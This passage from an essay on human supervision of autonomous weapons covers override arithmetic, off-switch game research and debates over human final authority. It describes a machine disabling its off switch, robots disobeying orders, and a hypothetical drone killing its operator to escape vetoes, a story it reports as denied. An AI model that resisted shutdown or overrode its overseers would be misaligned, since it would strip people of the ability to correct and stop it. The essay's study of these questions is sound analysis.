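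If these early accounts are right, people in aircraft made both mistakes, so neither case tests how well someone supervises an autonomous weapon. Both cases still help in comparing autonomous weapons with people, because the alternative to such a weapon is often a tired or frightened person who also misidentifies targets.

### Training on failures

Crews who have only seen a system work have little reason to check it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, but this did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

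Operators also need to find out whether their own decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the studies behind Vaccaro's results, found that most of those studies gave participants little chance to learn. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in studies where participants were told the outcomes. The reanalysis compares different studies, so something else about them could explain the difference.

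The Navy responded to the Gettysburg accident with 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million of fixes to Aegis, including its IFF software. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Training can encourage people to speak up, but two people looking at the same faulty display are likely to make the same mistake, so a second person helps most when they have information of their own.

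### Displays that show uncertainty

A display should tell the supervisor when the evidence is weak. On the Gettysburg, the most useful message would have been "IFF not working". To give this warning, the software only has to report the state of its equipment, not judge its own accuracy. Intermittent faults are harder to detect, but a crew can test the system regularly against aircraft they know to be friendly.

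Confidence scores are less dependable. A score of 99%, like the one for the floating shed, may lead a supervisor to ignore a good reason for doubt. People also don't always use information about reliability. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, describing an AI adviser as extensively tested increased switching by less than two percentage points. The West Point cadets responded much more strongly, which suggests that training and displays need to be combined.

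Explanations are similarly limited without feedback on outcomes. In the reanalysis of Vaccaro's studies, combinations of people and AI tended to beat the better of the two working alone when participants received both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. A supervisor who reads "matched on hull shape and speed" can't tell how far to trust the match without having seen how often such matches are wrong.

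### Asking for the person's view first

Most of Holbrook's participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to it before seeing the robot's. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's opinion first, so asking supervisors to answer first may still make them somewhat harder to sway.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or by showing it only on request. They cite a study of people planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. A crew with a loitering munition could look at the video and decide what the vehicle is before seeing the software's label. If they and the software disagreed, they could suspend the attack and get another view. A ship's crew with 20 seconds before a missile arrives does not have time to do this.

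### Smaller workloads

Giving each supervisor fewer weapons leaves more time for every check, as the earlier calculations of waiting times showed, but the experiments support it only indirectly. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, but those rounds changed the images and the time limit, not the number of decisions participants handled at once.

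Too little work is also dangerous. A supervisor who watches one quiet weapon all night may be as inattentive as Mackworth's volunteers. Shorter shifts would help. Giving the supervisor part of the job, such as identifying each new object, would also help, since Endsley and Kiris found that people who shared decisions with the computer recovered better when it failed.

### Testing the supervisors

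The differences between judges also suggest choosing supervisors by their record, which the experiments on advice have not tested. An armed force could replay recorded engagements in a simulator, mix in wrong attacks at random, and count each person's misses and false alarms. It should keep the invented targets used in these tests well away from live weapons, because a false track on a live Patriot system led to the death of a US Navy pilot in 2003.

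The tests would need enough cases to separate skill from luck, because someone who catches four wrong attacks out of five may be no better than someone who catches three. The tests would also need to include correct attacks that look suspicious, or a supervisor could get a perfect score by vetoing anything unusual. In a simulator, instructors can tell the supervisor what each vetoed target was, which they often can't do after a real mission.

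## When does allowing an override improve the expected result?

A supervisor's overrides improve the expected result, meaning the average over many attacks, if they prevent more harm by stopping wrong attacks than they cause by stopping right ones. To work this out, an armed force needs to know how often the weapon is wrong, how often the supervisor fails to stop a wrong attack, and how often the supervisor stops a right one. It also has to decide how much worse a wrong attack is than the loss of a right one. Sometimes even a fairly good supervisor makes the expected result worse, though there may still be moral reasons to keep one.

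### The rule for a single attack

An operator should abort an attack when:

chance it is wrong × harm of a wrong attack > chance it is right × cost of forgoing it

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as aborting a correct one, the operator should abort whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of attacking and aborting are equal (10% × 9 = 90% × 1). This means stopping many attacks that are probably correct. An operator who waits until a mistake seems more likely than not is treating the two errors as equally bad.

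The threshold depends on how much is lost by forgoing the attack. It may be as low as 1% for a munition that can easily attack later, but it rises towards 50% for a ship's gun facing a possible missile, because holding fire could lead to as many deaths as a wrongful shot.

The rule is for uncertain cases and doesn't replace the legal duty to stop once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian.

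### A thousand attacks

The following numbers are invented. A weapon begins 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. Its operator stops 60% of the wrong attacks and 10% of the right ones. An upgrade then cuts wrong attacks to two in 1,000, while the operator's rates stay the same.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong attacks stopped | 12 | 1.2 |
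| Right attacks stopped | 98 | 99.8 |
| Right attacks lost for each wrong one stopped | about 8 | about 83 |

Before the upgrade, the operator's overrides pay only if a wrong attack is more than about 8 times as bad as a lost right one. After it, the figure is about 83. A better machine makes the same supervisor less useful because there are far fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more right attacks to spoil. The general formula for the break-even figure is:

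(right attacks ÷ wrong attacks) × (share of right attacks stopped ÷ share of wrong attacks stopped)

The upgrade is still an improvement. If a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as a lost right one, the old weapon with its supervisor causes a total loss of 498 (eight wrong attacks at 50 each, plus 98 lost right ones). The new weapon causes a loss of 100 without a supervisor and about 140 with one.

The operator can adapt by demanding stronger evidence before stopping an attack. If the operator then stops only 30% of wrong attacks, but also only 1% of right ones, the break-even ratio for the new weapon falls from 83 to about 17, so allowing an override would again improve the expected result at a ratio of 50. If the operator instead becomes less attentive as the weapon improves, and stops 30% of wrong attacks but still 10% of right ones, the break-even ratio rises to about 166.

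### Why outside information changes the result

The calculation changes if the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a radio report.

Suppose one of the upgraded weapon's two remaining mistakes is an attack on a place that a friendly patrol has just entered. The operator steps in only when an outside report contradicts the weapon. This catches that mistake, but outdated or mistaken reports also lead the operator to stop three right attacks. The break-even figure is then 3, compared with 83 for the operator who second-guesses everything. Better image recognition would not make this operator less useful, because it would not reveal where the patrol is, but giving the software the patrol's reports might.

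*Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automated monitor who watch noisy, partly correlated signals. Designers usually set the automated monitor for its own best balance of misses and false alarms. The paper shows that this doesn't produce the best result for the pair, because the result also depends heavily on how the person responds to alerts. If a weapon refers doubtful targets to its operator, its designers should therefore test the weapon and operator together to choose how much doubt triggers a referral.

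### Choosing between a person and an automatic cut-off

The same arithmetic can determine who, or what, should respond to a malfunction. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose comparing the expected value of giving the task to a person with that of giving it to a machine. Their method needs each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. Counting only the costs of errors, each candidate's expected cost is:

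chance of a fault × miss rate × cost of a miss + chance of no fault × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a harbour gun develops a fault on one night in 100. A supervisor would miss 30% of the faults and needlessly shut the gun down on 1% of normal nights. An automatic cut-off would miss 10% of the faults but needlessly shut the gun down on 5% of normal nights. Over 10,000 nights, the cut-off would miss 20 fewer faults than the supervisor but cause 396 more needless shutdowns. The cut-off is better only if missing a fault is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless shutdown.

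If the gun developed a fault on one night in ten, that figure would fall to 1.8, and the cut-off would almost certainly be the better choice. In this example, the supervisor is the better choice when the gun is more reliable, because the supervisor raises fewer false alarms than the cut-off. A general presumption in favour of either human or machine judgement would therefore give the wrong answer for one of the two guns.

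### When there is too little time for a person

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method is based only on the accuracy of decisions. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a related analysis by the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, who also takes into account the time available after something goes wrong. In his model, the machine gets control when a person can't respond effectively in that time.

Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that control should pass between people and machines as conditions change, and that the usual principle of keeping a person as the final authority isn't always best. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed the pilot should brake, and above it the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. He says the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to slow down, and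 the alert may be false.

Inagaki uses a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6, a person has a limited time to veto the action. He counts only levels 1 to 5 as keeping the person in final authority, so by his standard, a human on the loop does not have final authority over the weapon.

Lack of time is a much stronger argument against requiring approval than against allowing a veto, because if a veto comes too late, the weapon does what it would have done anyway. A navy can therefore let a gun fire automatically at fast missiles and still give its crew a stop button for when they have time to use it.

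Someone must also decide when to switch to automatic mode. Inagaki cites experiments in which tired people were less likely to turn on automation when they should have. Other experiments suggested that when the workload rises suddenly, letting the computer decide when to turn it on may work better than leaving the choice to people. These findings are another reason for a captain to set the conditions for automatic fire before an attack.

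Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a car that detects danger when its driver has failed to brake. If the car only sounds a warning, the chance of preventing an accident is:

chance the computer recognises the danger × chance it notices the driver isn't braking × chance the driver responds

If the car brakes by itself, the last factor, the driver's response, no longer matters. With invented chances of 95%, 98% and 70%, a warning prevents 65% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. But needless braking is more dangerous than a needless warning, because the car may be hit from behind. Giving the computer longer to check reduces such mistakes, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

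Drivers in simulator experiments accepted automatic braking when they had failed to act, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they had chosen to make, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest "soft protection", such as a steering wheel that stiffens but lets the driver turn it anyway. A gun could similarly require its operator to confirm the order a second time before firing near a friendly aircraft.

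The analogy with driving is weaker when a machine takes over to attack. Automatic braking is usually the cautious choice, but a gun that fires because nobody had time to decide may kill people by mistake. The case for giving the gun that authority depends on how dangerous it would be to hold fire.

### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

So far, we have assumed that the machine obeys an override. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that could disable its own off switch would do better to leave the switch working.

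In their game, the machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. A perfectly rational person allows the action only if its value to them is positive.

Suppose a munition's software estimates that an attack would be worth +10 to its commander if right and −30 if wrong. The table shows the expected value of each option for two levels of doubt. The last row uses the operator from the earlier example.

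| What the munition does | 20% chance the attack is wrong | 2% chance the attack is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without asking | +2 | +9.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a perfectly rational operator | +8 | +9.8 |
| Asks an operator who stops 60% of wrong attacks and 10% of right ones | +4.8 | +8.6 |

Asking a rational operator gives the best result in both columns. The operator's decision gives the machine information, because a rational operator would switch it off only if the action were bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with this goal never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

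A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking a person, and loses if the person might make a mistake. A widely reported story seemed to show where this could lead. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone that got points for destroying air defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed the operator who kept vetoing its attacks. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

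None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but the story only illustrates the theory and is not evidence for it.

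### How human error weakens the argument

The last row of the table shows why the operator's mistakes matter. Asking this operator improves the expected result when the attack has a 20% chance of being wrong, but makes it slightly worse when the chance is 2%. At 2%, or 20 wrong attacks in 1,000, asking the operator broke even only when a wrong attack was about 8 times as bad as a lost right one, and here it is only three times as bad.

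Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows roughly what it should do, and the toddler would be very unlikely to use an off switch sensibly, so the car shouldn't offer one. To model less extreme cases, they assume a person who allows an action of value *U* with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 10, the person wrongly allows an action worth −1 nearly half the time, but one worth −30 only about 5% of the time. If the machine's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve, its gain from deferring is:

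σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of correction

Here μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures the machine's uncertainty about that value. Responsiveness is how much more willing the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is any decision that reverses the machine's best guess. The gain therefore grows as the machine becomes less certain and shrinks as the person's decisions become more random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

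Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. For example, a munition that was uncertain about every target would keep requesting confirmation from its crew, even for tanks in an empty desert.

### Should a machine ever disobey?

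A machine that always obeys people will repeat their mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare such a machine with one that infers what a person wants from their orders and acts on that. They prove that unless the person is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes involves disobeying.

This assumes that the machine has a good model of what people care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a machine whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer, because the machine became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

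A munition's software might assess targets only by their type and distance from civilians. If the crew ordered it to spare a tank in an empty field during a ceasefire, a munition that acted on its own estimate might treat the order as a mistake and attack. The order is right because of the ceasefire, which the software's model leaves out.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a machine should obey its first few orders and check whether its model can explain them. If the model often fails to explain them, the machine should keep obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now.

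For weapons, this advice is much more convincing for orders to stop than for orders to attack, because obeying a mistaken order to attack may kill civilians. For example, it could be useful to design a weapon so that it won't strike a marked hospital even when ordered to.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a machine may do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares the machine's goal.

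In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is an older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

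If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which type of code it has. The person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of +1. If the assistant instead runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, the person knows that any request concerns newer code and approves it only on version 2.0. The average rises to +1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer to the person without lowering the best achievable result if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. When neither is true, giving the person more information or letting the machine send a few more messages never lowers the best achievable result, but the machine may then do best by deferring less often.

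A weapon might have detailed radar data that it can't send over a low-bandwidth link, while its operator knows about a ceasefire that isn't in the weapon's data. Adding a video feed might improve their combined results and still leave some decisions that the software would make better alone. That doesn't justify letting the weapon disable its stop command, because the software does better alone only if it and the operator have the same goal and each can predict how the other will act. An army can't be sure of either with a new weapon.

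### Where these models fail in war

Many autonomous weapons run on fixed rules and have no estimate of what their commander wants, so the theorems about deference don't apply to them. Such a weapon obeys a stop command only if engineers built it to and the command reaches it.

The off-switch game also assumes that asking the operator carries no penalty. In the earlier example, when a munition has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking the fallible operator raises the expected result by 2.8. If the delay would lower it by more than that, perhaps because the tank is about to escape, attacking immediately would be better. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original game's main conclusions depend on human feedback carrying no penalty.

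Human error in war may also differ from the model, which assumes that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. The crew of the USS Vincennes was under stress when it mistakenly shot down an airliner carrying 290 people.

These games also leave out the enemy, who can forge an order to stop, or send civilian vehicles to make a correct attack look wrong. Either tactic would cause an honest and careful operator to stop more correct attacks.

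Considering only a single decision understates the benefit of overriding a runaway failure, in which one wrong attack leads to others. If each wrong attack that the operator stopped in the first example would have led to seven more, stopping 12 would prevent 96 in total, and the break-even figure would fall from about 8 to about 1.

A commander rarely knows the numbers this calculation needs. The force may never learn which of the attacks it stopped were right, and people disagree about how many lost targets would justify one dead civilian. The calculation can still help if the commander can give a range. A commander who thinks a wrong attack is between 5 and 50 times as bad as stopping a right one can't decide whether to allow overrides that break even at 8. But that commander should allow overrides based on outside reports, which break even at 3, and should tell the operator of the upgraded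 weapon not to override it based on the same images it uses.

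## Should a human have the last word over a more accurate machine?

A commander who cares only about expected results would tell the operator of a very accurate weapon not to second-guess it. Many people would still want the operator to have the last word. Some presume the operator is more likely to be right, while others would want a human to have final authority even if the weapon is more likely to be right.

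Evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes can refute the presumption, but not the claim that a human should have final authority. It can still show how many more mistakes that authority would lead to.

| Argument for the human | Claim it supports | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| People understand context and intentions better | The presumption | Tests in which software judges the same situations better |
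| People can show mercy | Final authority, but only to stop attacks | Supervisors who never see the people under attack |
| A person must answer for each attack | Final authority | A fair way to hold commanders and designers responsible instead |
| Only a moral agent should decide to kill | Final authority | Supervisors who approve targets with hardly any thought |
| Killing by machine denies people's dignity | Final authority over attacks on people | Many more innocent deaths under human control |

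### What people understand that software may not

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two others with guns.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, compared such hopes with the record of US military operations. Its analyst Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a position the soldiers had been fired on from before. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one of the people seemed to have a weapon slung over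 their back. The soldiers opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four other people, all aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. Knowing the context made the soldiers more likely to make this mistake, because it led them to expect another attack.

Several people contributed to a mistaken attack on a convoy in Uruzgan province in February 2010, and the helicopter pilots' judgement ended it. A drone crew had watched the convoy for hours and described it to troops on the ground as more of a threat than the imagery analysts' reports suggested. The analysts had also reported children, but the troops never heard this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The pilots stopped and radioed that there might be civilians when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. The case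 supports letting people stop attacks, but gives little reason to presume that they are right when they order one.

### Fear, anger and self-preservation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. In an essay published by UNODA (2017), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A robot could let the car come closer, because the army would lose only a machine if the car turned out to be a threat.

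Arkin also expects robots to be free of the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement. He thinks designers could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which he partly blames for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. But in 2017 he thought machines able to reason ethically in battle were probably a decade or two away.

His point about self-preservation applies only when the robot is the only thing at risk. A ship's gun protects a crew, so holding fire endangers people. Safety also doesn't always make people careful. Drone crews operate far from danger, yet CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. Lewis attributes this to a complicated command structure and poor information sharing, and limits the finding to that period.

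Removing anger may also mean removing compassion, which Human Rights Watch regards as an important check on the killing of civilians. It also worried that dictators could turn robots on their own people without fearing that their troops would refuse to fire. A machine built to follow the law strictly might not carry out such an order, unless the dictator had disabled that feature.

A soldier may show mercy to an enemy he could lawfully kill, because the man is young or looks terrified. If accuracy is the measure, the soldier has made a mistake by sparing a correct target. Mercy is therefore a reason to let people stop an attack even when the weapon is right, but not a reason to let them order one.

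### How a machine could refuse to fire

Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", a separate piece of software that must approve each attack before the weapon can fire. It works in three steps:

1. It checks the attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the force's rules of engagement.
2. It checks that a commander's orders require the attack. Being lawful isn't enough.
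3. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to disable the target while minimising other damage.

The governor depends on the weapon identifying everything correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure this when fighters don't wear uniforms. A rule against bombing cemeteries doesn't protect a cemetery that the software mistakes for a field.

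Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, tested a related program that briefs operators before a mission. One scenario was based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. The program correctly reported that the orders required an attack on the fighters but that the law prohibited attacking them near cultural property. The test showed that the program could retrieve the right rules, but it did not show that a weapon could recognise a cemetery.

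### Does the law require a human to judge?

Jensen (2020) argues in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* that the law does not currently require a person to decide which targets to select and attack, because states have not agreed to such a requirement. In his article on precautions, he adds that Article 57 prescribes a particular analysis, which autonomous systems may one day carry out as well as people or better. On this view, the law requires sound judgement, which either a person or a machine could exercise.

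The ICRC disagrees. In a passage Jensen quotes, it says the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that AI systems must enable combatants to make them. Jensen cites a reply from the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks this human-centred approach is a product of the law's history and could change with the times.

Since Jensen wrote, the UN group has adopted its text on control and human judgement, though the text isn't binding. This makes Jensen's conclusion weaker than it was in 2020, but still defensible.

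A harder problem for his view is how to tell whether a machine's judgement is sound. Someone can often check afterwards whether an object was a tank, but nobody can check in the same way whether three expected civilian deaths were excessive for destroying it. Developers could train software to match the decisions of experienced commanders, but human judgement would then be the standard, and the software could only apply it more consistently. The claim that a machine is "more accurate" is therefore much clearer for identifying targets than for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

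### Certifying the weapon instead of relying on its supervisor

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept". She argues that a person who must decide in seconds, under stress and with poor information, has little meaningful control. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she describes how the pilots of two American F-15s mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones over northern Iraq in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

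She proposes certification at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers would have to prove that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it can respond to unexpected events. She believes armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that could pass this test for moving targets. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already outperforms pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets.

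In 2019 Cummings did not think any weapon could pass certification for use against moving targets. Image-recognition software failed when vehicles appeared in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side, and engineers did not know how to predict such errors. The software has improved since, but in the 2026 tests described earlier it still often failed to recognise unfamiliar objects as unfamiliar. A certificate is therefore good evidence of how a weapon will perform only in conditions like those it was tested in.

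Certifying the weapon also can't correct a mistake about where to send it. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. A more accurate weapon would have hit the same building. Cummings acknowledges that a pilot watching a weapon's camera sometimes has a moment to redirect it, but doubts that people can judge well under such pressure. They sometimes can, as a NATO pilot did in the same war when he steered a weapon away from a church.

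Lewis wants states to judge weapons by outcomes, comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or things. If autonomous weapons do so less often, he argues, the duty to take feasible precautions may even require their use. To explain why following rules isn't enough, he cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, though they were never at fault. The self-driving cars obeyed the rules of the road but couldn't anticipate bad human drivers.

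Lewis wants to keep people involved but have them use their judgement earlier, when they have time. From 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and planned alternatives to heavy weapons. They caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. In discussing the Navy jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, he points to the earlier decision not to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

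Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects that comparing people with machines is misleading because software influences people's decisions, its learning is shaped by people, and many mistakes result from a chain of errors by both. States also have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be. Bo is right that errors are often hard to attribute to just the person or the machine. But an armed force can avoid this problem by testing the same weapon and crew with and without an override. If the crew's interventions make the results worse, that is evidence against the presumption for that task, regardless of who caused each error.

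### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, argued publicly about the reliability of AI in weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which take humans out of the loop entirely.

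In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted.

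Amodei's objection is mainly about accuracy at the time, so it is close to the presumption in favour of human judgement. He did not argue that a person should have the last word even over a more reliable machine. A weapon that passed Cummings's tests could meet much of his objection, though newer models would need new tests.

Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. A munition that nobody can call back could still fit that assurance, because a person launches it. A limit to "lawful" uses adds little protection if Jensen is right that the law does not require a human decision. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow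 to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that new contract language made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

Fortune reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. The serious objection is that an elected government, not a contractor, should set military policy. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government but claimed the right not to supply a product he considered unsafe. The objection leaves open whether the models were reliable.

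By 5 March, the government had imposed penalties that Anthropic planned to challenge in court, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). The Lieber Institute notes that the Pentagon's resulting agreement with Anthropic's rival OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Those requirements don't guarantee that someone can stop every weapon.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

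In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles: a safeguard against failure, someone who can be held accountable, and a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

As the earlier calculations showed, a person can be a useful safeguard without being more accurate than the weapon. The person's other two roles would matter even if the weapon never made a mistake.

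Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that after an autonomous weapon carries out an unlawful attack, everyone from the commander to the programmer could blame the weapon's complexity. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, replies that soldiers' honest mistakes also often go unpunished, so the gap in accountability matters only if these weapons make it larger. Bo accepts that a gap already exists but argues that states should reduce it rather than treat it as inevitable. A person given the last word can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had a real chance to make it.

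The same condition applies to moral agency. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person proposed as a target by Lavender, a program with a reported error rate of 10%. The Lieber Institute describes this review as frequently little more than a rubber stamp. Lavender recommends targets and isn't an autonomous weapon, but the officers' role resembled that of a supervisor who must approve each attack. If they barely considered the person they were about to kill, their approval did little to satisfy the moral argument for having them there.

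Careful human decisions can also be terrible. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024; previously published as Devitt) argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current AI-assisted wars. Conroy thinks autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do, but only if states invest in making them do so.

The argument from dignity is that a person attacked by a machine can't appeal to the humanity they share with the other side. An obvious reply is that a soldier under artillery fire can't appeal to the gunner either. Defenders can answer that the gunner, or the officer who gave the order, could at least have considered the people under fire. The argument is strongest for weapons that target people, which the ICRC has wanted banned since 2021. It is very weak for a gun that shoots down missiles, because missiles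 carry no people.

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges both the moral claim that killing requires a human decision and the practical claim that machines can't follow the law without human understanding. Lewis cites a related argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma if autonomous weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do. Suppose human control leads to five civilian deaths where a machine would have caused two. It would be hard to justify the three additional deaths to the victims' families by saying that a person had made the decision.

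That trade-off arises when people select the targets, but seldom when they can only stop attacks. In the earlier example of an upgraded weapon, the main drawback of the operator's vetoes was that the army lost targets, while fewer civilians came under attack by mistake.

### A person may stop an attack but not order one

Arkin and colleagues propose a rule much like this. Their governor controls a setting called permission to fire, and an override reverses it.

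| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | Safeguards on the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | Weapon can't fire | – |
| Do not fire | Overrides | Weapon can fire | Two people, warnings and a report |
| Fire | None | Weapon can fire | – |
| Fire | Overrides | Weapon can't fire | None before the stop takes effect |

To override a refusal, the operator must read and acknowledge an explanation of each rule that the attack would break. Two people, ideally the operator and their superior, must then enter codes. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues include this option because a commander facing an imminent catastrophe might feel compelled to break the law and accept the guilt. But they generally recommend leaving it out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

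The design would have a flaw if one control reversed the governor's decision. An operator trying to stop an attack might press it just after the governor has withdrawn permission, and so accidentally ask the weapon to fire. The two-person check should prevent that, but a separate stop button that always withholds permission would be safer.

Stopping a weapon from firing can also get people killed. Suppose a fleet's guns correctly respond to 100 missiles during a war, and supervisors mistakenly stop ten of these responses. If the guns have an 80% chance of destroying each missile, eight more missiles get through on average because of these mistakes. If each of those kills 20 sailors, 160 people die. The supervisors' authority saves lives overall only if it prevents the guns from shooting down more than one airliner with 160 people on board. It could be worth keeping near a busy air route,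 but it is hard to justify on these grounds in an empty ocean.

The ban on ordering attacks can also go wrong. An enemy drone might transmit a stolen friendly identification code, so the gun would not fire. A sailor who sees the drone diving at the ship would be right to order the shot, but there would be no time for two people to enter codes. The ship would need another weapon that the crew can aim themselves.

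### Authority that varies with the task and the time

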